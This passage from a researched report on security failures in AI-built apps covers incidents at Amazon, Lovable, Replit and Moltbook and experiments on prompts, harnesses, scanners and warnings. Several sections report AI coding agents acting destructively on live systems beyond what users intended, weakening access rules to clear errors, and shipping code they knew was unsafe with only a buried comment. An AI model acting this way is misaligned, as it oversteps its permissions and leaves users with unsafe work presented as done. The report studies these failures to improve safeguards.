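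Amazon attributes this to human error. A spokesperson later told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. According to GeekWire, the company also said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, that it affected one service in one region, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Even if all of this is true, the case isn't very different from Lemkin's. In both, an agent had more power over a live system than its user had intended, although the users at AWS were professionals. Neither case involved a flaw in AI-written code.

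### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. On 5 March, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times then reported that a briefing note for a meeting of the company's retail engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

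Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times claim that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion alone can't show whether Amazon was hiding an embarrassing finding or removing a mistaken one.

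NDTV reports that, according to internal documents Business Insider obtained, Amazon's AI assistant Q helped trigger an incident on 2 March that lost the company 120,000 orders. This may be the case of the outdated wiki. The outage on 5 March lost 6.3 million orders, over 50 times as many, but has no established link to AI. It followed a change that someone had put live without the formal documentation and approval process.

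The same documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, during which two people must review an engineer's work before any change. Amazon's denial and the reports of a new rule could therefore both be right, because the reset covers every change to those systems, not just those involving AI. The senior sign-off in the Financial Times report is more relevant here, since it would turn the common claim that experienced engineers catch what others miss into company policy. But Amazon denies adding such a rule, and even if it had, that would only be evidence that managers believe the claim.

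A second reader might have stopped the change on 5 March, but would have caught the bad advice only by knowing that the wiki was out of date. Some of the earlier failures happened because the requirement for two people to approve a change was missing or bypassed, according to the internal review excerpted in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people relied on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, these engineers could review code and had stopped doing so, much as Willison feared in his own case.

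The simpler version of the story has spread anyway. In the introduction to their experiment, Jost and colleagues mention an outage that led Amazon to involve senior engineers over "Gen-AI-assisted" changes. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), goes further and attributes outages in both the shop and AWS to such changes. The outages are weak evidence about AI-written code, and better evidence that large professional teams sometimes skip their own safeguards.

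### Failures that may have nothing to do with AI-written code

In April 2026 Lovable had a permission failure in its own platform. A researcher who uses the name weezerOSINT reported that anyone with a free account could reach other users' source code, database credentials and conversations with the AI, according to TMTPost's *AI 批量造 App，也在批量埋雷*. The researcher had reported the problem 48 days earlier through HackerOne, which passes such reports to companies and marked this one as a duplicate.

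Lovable first denied a data breach. It later apologized and said a February change to its back-end permissions had accidentally reopened access to chats on public projects, but it hasn't confirmed all of the wider claims, according to VPNCentral. The security firm Halborn says the change undid a protection Lovable had added only in December.

Lovable's engineers had already recognised this risk and dealt with it once. A reviewer who didn't know what the earlier fix was for could have missed the mistake, but an automated test that tried to open a stranger's chat would have failed as soon as the protection disappeared. There is no proof that AI wrote the February change, although Lovable sells an AI coding tool. Either way, the incident shows that professionals make permission mistakes.

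The Moltbook report could cause a similar confusion, because Wiz compares the exposed database to an earlier leak at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Wiz doesn't say that AI wrote the software behind that leak. A company that makes AI can lose data through ordinary human error, so a list of vibe coding breaches shouldn't include the DeepSeek leak without evidence of how the code was written.

### What case reports can and cannot show

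The table compares the cases. Its last column covers whether a colleague who read only the changed code would have noticed the problem.

| Case | Who was responsible | What failed | How it came to light | Would reading the changed code have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable sites, 2025 | Mostly unknown; a Lovable employee maintained one | Database rules | A rival's employee looked | Only if the rules were part of what the colleague read |
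| Moltbook, 2026 | Technology executive who wrote no code | Database rules | Security researchers looked | Only if the rules were part of what the colleague read |
| Replit deletion, 2025 | Software founder and investor | Agent's power over live data | The user posted about it | No |
| AWS and Kiro, 2025 | Professional engineers | Agent's power over a live system | Employees spoke to the press | Probably not |
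| Amazon shop, 2 March 2026 | Professional engineers | Probably bad advice from an AI tool | Leaked documents | Unlikely |
| Amazon shop, 5 March 2026 | Professional engineers | Unapproved change; AI link unproved | Customers couldn't shop | Possibly |
| Lovable platform, 2026 | Professional engineers | Permission change; AI link unproved | An outside researcher looked | Possibly |

Cases like these are good evidence of how failures happen. Knowing the pitfalls does not guarantee safety, despite the common claim that it does, since the engineers at AWS presumably knew what excessive permissions can do. The cases also show that reviewing code is too narrow a safeguard, for experts as well as for the salon owner, when an agent can act directly on a live system.

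These cases can't show which group fails more often, because some failures are more likely to become public than others. Wiz examined Moltbook after it had gone viral. Lemkin had an audience and told it what had happened. Amazon's outage was obvious to millions of shoppers, but much of the evidence about its causes comes from leaked documents, and other companies may keep similar documents private. A leak from the salon's app would probably not make the news, and the owner might never learn of it. Quieter cases do occasionally surface. TMTPost retells a story from The Verge about Bob Starr, who found an injection flaw in his AI-built site months after launching it. The article calls him a developer but gives no further background and mentions no harm.

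Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-developers have published 100,000 apps, of which 1,000 fail seriously in a year, and that professionals have published 1,000, of which 100 do. Non-developers then have ten times as many failures, but the professionals' apps are ten times as likely to fail (10% against 1%). If journalists hear about 1% of the non-developers' failures and 10% of the professionals', there will be ten news stories about each group. There could also be ten about each if the non-developers' apps were more likely to fail, so the number of stories alone can't show which group's apps are riskier.

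Scans find some of the failures that never make the news, but they usually don't identify who built the software. *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Crissy Field found email addresses that anyone could retrieve on 7,403 Lovable sites. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that about 4,000 of the 159,041 apps researchers checked were leaking sensitive data. Official records also leave out the builders. The entry for the 2025 Lovable flaw describes the fault and the company's objection to it, but not who built the affected sites or whether anyone had read their database rules.

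## Tests of measures meant to protect people who cannot read code

The salon owner has probably never heard of database rules, so a safeguard helps her only if she can use it without knowing what it guards against. Researchers have tested several possible safeguards, but mostly on agents working alone or on people who can program.

### A security paragraph that anyone could paste

For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Darko Andročec of the University of Zagreb wrote descriptions of 100 web apps, from a page that greets a visitor by name to systems with several kinds of user. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built every app twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The same set of scanners then checked all 400 apps.

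The paragraph was the same every time, and the salon owner could paste it without understanding it. It lists protections such as safe password storage, including the rule missing from the salon's app: "Enforce proper access control so users can act only on their own resources".

With the paragraph, the scanners reported 35% fewer problems per app. The average fell from 20.2 to 13.2 for Claude Code and from 20.0 to 13.8 for Codex, so the two tools gave similar results. Serious findings in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54.

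Most of the improvement was in problems such as missing security headers (settings that tell a browser to block certain attacks) and weak cookie settings, which are worth fixing. But scanners rarely recognise a missing permission check, and Andročec didn't confirm any finding by attacking the apps, so the experiment can't show whether the agents followed the instruction about users' own resources, the one that matters most to the salon's customers.

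The paragraph also tended to make agents build the protections it listed into apps that had no use for them. In 38 pairs of apps whose descriptions involved no user accounts, 36 of the versions with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those without it. The average number of outside packages per app rose from about three to more than six, and warnings about serious known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344.

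The number of warnings per package barely changed, so the paragraph didn't lead agents to riskier packages on average, but it gave the owner more packages to keep up to date, which she is unlikely to do. Serious warnings varied a lot with the choice of package, though. Among the Node.js apps built with the paragraph that used certain password, session or database packages, the 67 that included at least one needing extra build tools averaged 5.1 serious warnings each, while the 12 that used only simpler equivalents had none. Andročec noticed this after the fact, and 11 of the 12 came from Claude Code, but a platform could easily test a list of preferred packages.

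Someone also has to remember to include the paragraph. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, recommends putting concise, specific instructions in a file that the coding tool reads automatically. An app builder could include such a file in every project. Leaving the owner to write her own would be riskier, as the project with the Caesar cipher shows.

### Saying what must stay private

A much shorter instruction can work too. Between February and June 2024, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues had 80 freelance developers write the registration step of a website (*The AI tool can't make it any worse*, 2026). Half of them were told, "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." Within each group, half were told to use an AI tool and the rest could choose whether to use one.

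On a seven-point security scale, first versions averaged 1.3 with neither instruction, 0.3 with only the AI instruction, 4.0 with only the security sentence and 3.3 with both. Of the 40 developers who got the security sentence, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it. Only six of the 40 who didn't get it protected the passwords at all in their first version.

Writing the sentence requires no programming knowledge. The salon owner could write a similar one saying that a customer must never see another customer's booking, a rule she knows better than any developer she might hire. She left it out of her first prompt because it seemed obvious. An app builder could ask her who may see each kind of information before it writes any code. That wouldn't help with protections she has no reason to think of, such as a limit on login attempts, so she would still need the general paragraph.

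### Stronger models and stricter agents

Deng and colleagues also tested weaker and stronger models and a stricter agent harness (the instructions, tools and checks around the model) on the same 70 flaw-producing tasks they had used to compare prompts. The stricter harness added security instructions written by Addy Osmani, the engineer who promoted the term "agentic engineering". Each setting had 210 runs.

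| Setting | Share of runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert prompt with GPT-5.6 Terra (the baseline) | 25.7% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Security instructions added to the harness | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
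| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

The two best measures each cut the rate by more than half, and their results differ by only two runs. The harness instructions have the advantage that a platform can add them for everyone. Moving to the strongest model didn't help, but this comparison covered only one step within one family of models, and the newer models tested on SusVibes have improved more.

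The weak result for self-review is relevant to the advice that beginners should simply ask the agent to check its work, but Deng and colleagues' prompt didn't mention security. When Sun and colleagues asked agents specifically to review unsafe code the agents had just written, the agents spotted the flaw about 70% of the time. Asking "Could one customer open another customer's booking?" is probably much better than asking "Is everything all right?"

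Detailed technical prompts did badly here, while Andročec's list of technical requirements helped. This is probably because his list named the protections, whereas the detailed prompts described how to build a feature but omitted the protection it needed. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand.

No setting eliminated every flaw, and half of the 70 flaws came back under at least three of the eight settings. In 22% of cases, the same setting gave different results on different runs, so one safe result doesn't guarantee that the next run will be safe. Nobody tested the two best measures together, and the researchers tracked only one known flaw per task, so the agents may have added others.

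If the best prompt reduced all six flaws in the salon's app at the same rate, about 2.6 would remain on average. Assuming each flaw survives independently, the chance that the owner's customers would still be exposed to at least one is over 95%.

### Scanners in the app builder

The audit of 200 live apps gives the best idea of how good an automatic check could be. An agent filtered the suspected flaws, partly by trying harmless attacks on the live sites, and the researchers then rejected only 8% of those that remained. A list with so few false alarms would be useful even to someone who can't check it herself.

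The four audits of each app took about 39 minutes of computing time on average, not counting the later attacks. That seems short enough to be practical before an app goes public, at least for one that will hold customers' details. But security specialists designed the process, and they didn't test whether an agent could then fix the problems the audits found without breaking something else.

Ordinary scanners produce much longer lists. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) ran one on seven prototypes they had built with AI, none longer than about 6,000 lines. It reported 970 issues, or about 139 per prototype. (The severity counts in the paper add up to only 914.) The salon owner couldn't sort 139 warnings, and telling the agent to fix them all is risky. When Waseem and colleagues asked their assistant to fix a display problem, it repeatedly added hundreds of lines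 without success. They eventually found the cause, a simple mismatch, by reading the code. In another project, the assistant changed how one part handled logins, which locked out the parts that depended on it.

A short list of reported problems can also mislead. Andročec's source code scanners reported about seven problems per app in Python and Node.js, but only 0.6 in PHP, another common language for websites. Scans of the running apps found about 11 per app in all three. The low PHP count probably reflects a weak scanner rather than cleaner code, since the scanner for that language reported only four problems in 60 apps. A beginner who saw a nearly empty report would have no way of knowing this.

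Outsiders' scans of live sites indirectly test how well a platform's protections work. The share of Lovable projects found exposing data fell from about 10% in Matt Palmer's check in spring 2025 to 2.5% in a later, much larger scan. The scans differed in how sites were chosen and what was checked, though Lovable's protections may well have improved. Crissy Field still found thousands of exposed sites in November 2026. WeLiveSecurity's *Is that new (vibe coded) app safe?* describes a Lovable-hosted app with more than 100,000 views in which a researcher found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them reportedly critical. Lovable said it had fixed the problems.

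None of the three large scans would have caught the salon's flaw, because it lets a logged-in customer fetch another customer's booking. A built-in scanner could also miss it if it only checked whether the database had access rules, because faulty rules like Linkable's would pass. A better check would create two test customers and have each request the other's records, though the platform would still have to identify bookings as private.

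### Safe default settings

Making new apps private by default would protect people who never open the settings page, and would prevent many of the exposures that RedAccess found. Deng and colleagues suggest that agents should automatically keep secret files out of public copies and replace default passwords before publishing. Neither step depends on what the app is for, so a platform can do both for everyone.

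Access rules are harder, but a default can still make a mistake easier to notice. If the database refuses every request until a rule allows it, and the agent forgets the rule for bookings, the salon's customers see an empty page and the owner notices at once. With an open database, the same omission exposes the bookings while the page appears to work normally.

When she then reports the empty page, the quickest fix is a rule that lets every signed-in customer read every booking, which restores the page but also brings back the original flaw. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, flaws of this kind, in which an agent weakens a protection to clear an error, were the most likely to come back. They returned in 13 of 27 baseline runs, and in seven of 27 with either the stricter harness or the "ready for production" prompt. A platform could reduce the danger by asking the owner in plain language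 whether every customer should be able to see all the bookings, and refusing to publish such a rule until she answers.

### Warnings

Many tools warn the user instead of blocking anything. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) tested whether warnings work on 76 freelance developers who had to store users' passwords. In three of the four groups, the developers used a ChatGPT-like assistant rigged to suggest MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords that lets attackers crack them quickly.

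Security prompts, warnings about the AI's suggestion and official password guidelines all made the developers more aware of security. Even so, 32% of those notified that the suggestion was insecure accepted a weak version, mistakenly thinking it was safe and often expressing confidence in it. The salon owner, who cannot program, would have even less basis for choosing between the assistant's code and the warning, though she might also defer to the warning more readily because she has no opinion of her own to defend. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who cannot program heed such warnings more or less often than developers do.

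A direct request works better than that figure might suggest. In the password experiment by Yardim and colleagues, 41 developers who had first handed in unprotected passwords were asked to store them securely, and 35 did so or tried to. The six who declined had all used Base64, which anyone can reverse, and believed the passwords were already protected.

Agents, too, sometimes warn about a flaw instead of fixing it. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent recognised the risk but delivered the unsafe code anyway, often with a comment or a recommendation. A comment in the code doesn't help someone who never opens the code. Deng and colleagues want an unresolved risk to stop the agent from finishing the task. That would suit the salon owner much better, but if the tool often blocks her for no good reason, she will look for a way round it.

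### Official advice and a second pair of eyes

Security agencies mostly address organisations and toolmakers. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in March 2026 that AI coding tools must be designed and trained not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. He also saw an opportunity, since software written by hand is "consistently vulnerable" too. The centre's technical leaders called current vibe coding an intolerable risk for many organisations, Computer Weekly reported. Their "commandments" include secure defaults in the models, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding tools must not propagate vulnerabilities, says NCSC head* (2026). A handbook on coding agents, listed in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Publications* for October 2026, is for security practitioners and developers.

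*Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)*, published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security in 2026, has the most relevant advice for the salon owner. It says that people with little programming experience can build projects with AI, but that secure code for real use still takes technical expertise. It recommends more review, testing and approval as the risk rises, so a prototype without sensitive data needs much less than a login system that holds personal information. The guide also warns that models tend to agree with their users, so "This is safe now, isn't it?" is a bad way to ask. It recommends neutral questions and says that the AI's agreement doesn't prove the code is secure.

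Deng and colleagues go further and say people should treat generated apps as prototypes and not casually expose them to real users. Under that advice, a salon that wants online bookings would need to find a reviewer or buy an existing product.

Large companies can assign the review to a senior employee, as Amazon reportedly did for AI-assisted changes, though it denies adding such a rule. The salon owner would have to pay a reviewer. At the $50 per feature that Haynes assumed for professional review, checking an app with ten features would cost $500, about as much as two years of Replit's cheaper paid plan. She could save money by asking the reviewer to start with logins, access rules and secret keys, and by doing some of the work herself.

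| Step | What the salon owner can do | What still takes expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Set the requirements | Say who may see what, and paste a published security paragraph | Noticing a missing rule, and deciding whether the added packages are worth having |
| Test the app | Sign in as one customer and try to open another's booking | Sending altered requests straight to the server |
| Run a scanner | Start it and ask the agent to fix what it finds | Spotting false alarms, and checking that a fix hasn't weakened something else |
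| Publish | Leave out personal details the app doesn't need | Estimating how much risk remains |

Customers can do very little to protect themselves. WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's site, advises them to check who made an app and how established the company is, but neither check would reveal the missing condition in the salon's database request.

### Does built-in protection narrow the gap?

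The answer depends on whether the platform removes flaws that an experienced developer would have caught anyway. If each app again has six flaws and the developer catches 80% of them, the owner releases 6 flaws and the developer 1.2, a gap of 4.8. Suppose the platform removes four flaws that look much the same in every app, such as unsafe database instructions and exposed keys, leaving two that depend on what the app is for.

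If the developer was equally good at catching general and app-specific flaws, the owner now releases 2 flaws and the developer 0.4. The gap shrinks to 1.6, although the owner's app still has five times as many flaws. If the developer had caught all four general flaws but less than half of the app-specific ones, the developer still releases 1.2 and the gap is only 0.8. A developer who reliably catches app-specific flaws would release none, so the gap would be the owner's 2 flaws, which the platform can't recognise.

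The evidence on people leans towards the second case. Most of the engineers Bappy and colleagues observed missed permission problems or never looked for them, and apps built by professionals often have such flaws too. In that case, built-in protection would remove much of the experts' advantage, because it automates what they do most reliably. But those engineers had at most five years' experience, and a specialist who always tests permissions would still have a real advantage over the salon owner.

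Protection could also change what people release. An owner who sees a green tick might put online a customer list she would otherwise have kept on her own computer. If a platform halves the flaws in each app but twice as many apps with the same kind of data go public, the total number of flaws in public apps stays the same. Researchers could test for this by randomly turning a platform's protections on or off for new users, then comparing the flaws in their apps and the number of apps they publish that contain other people's details.
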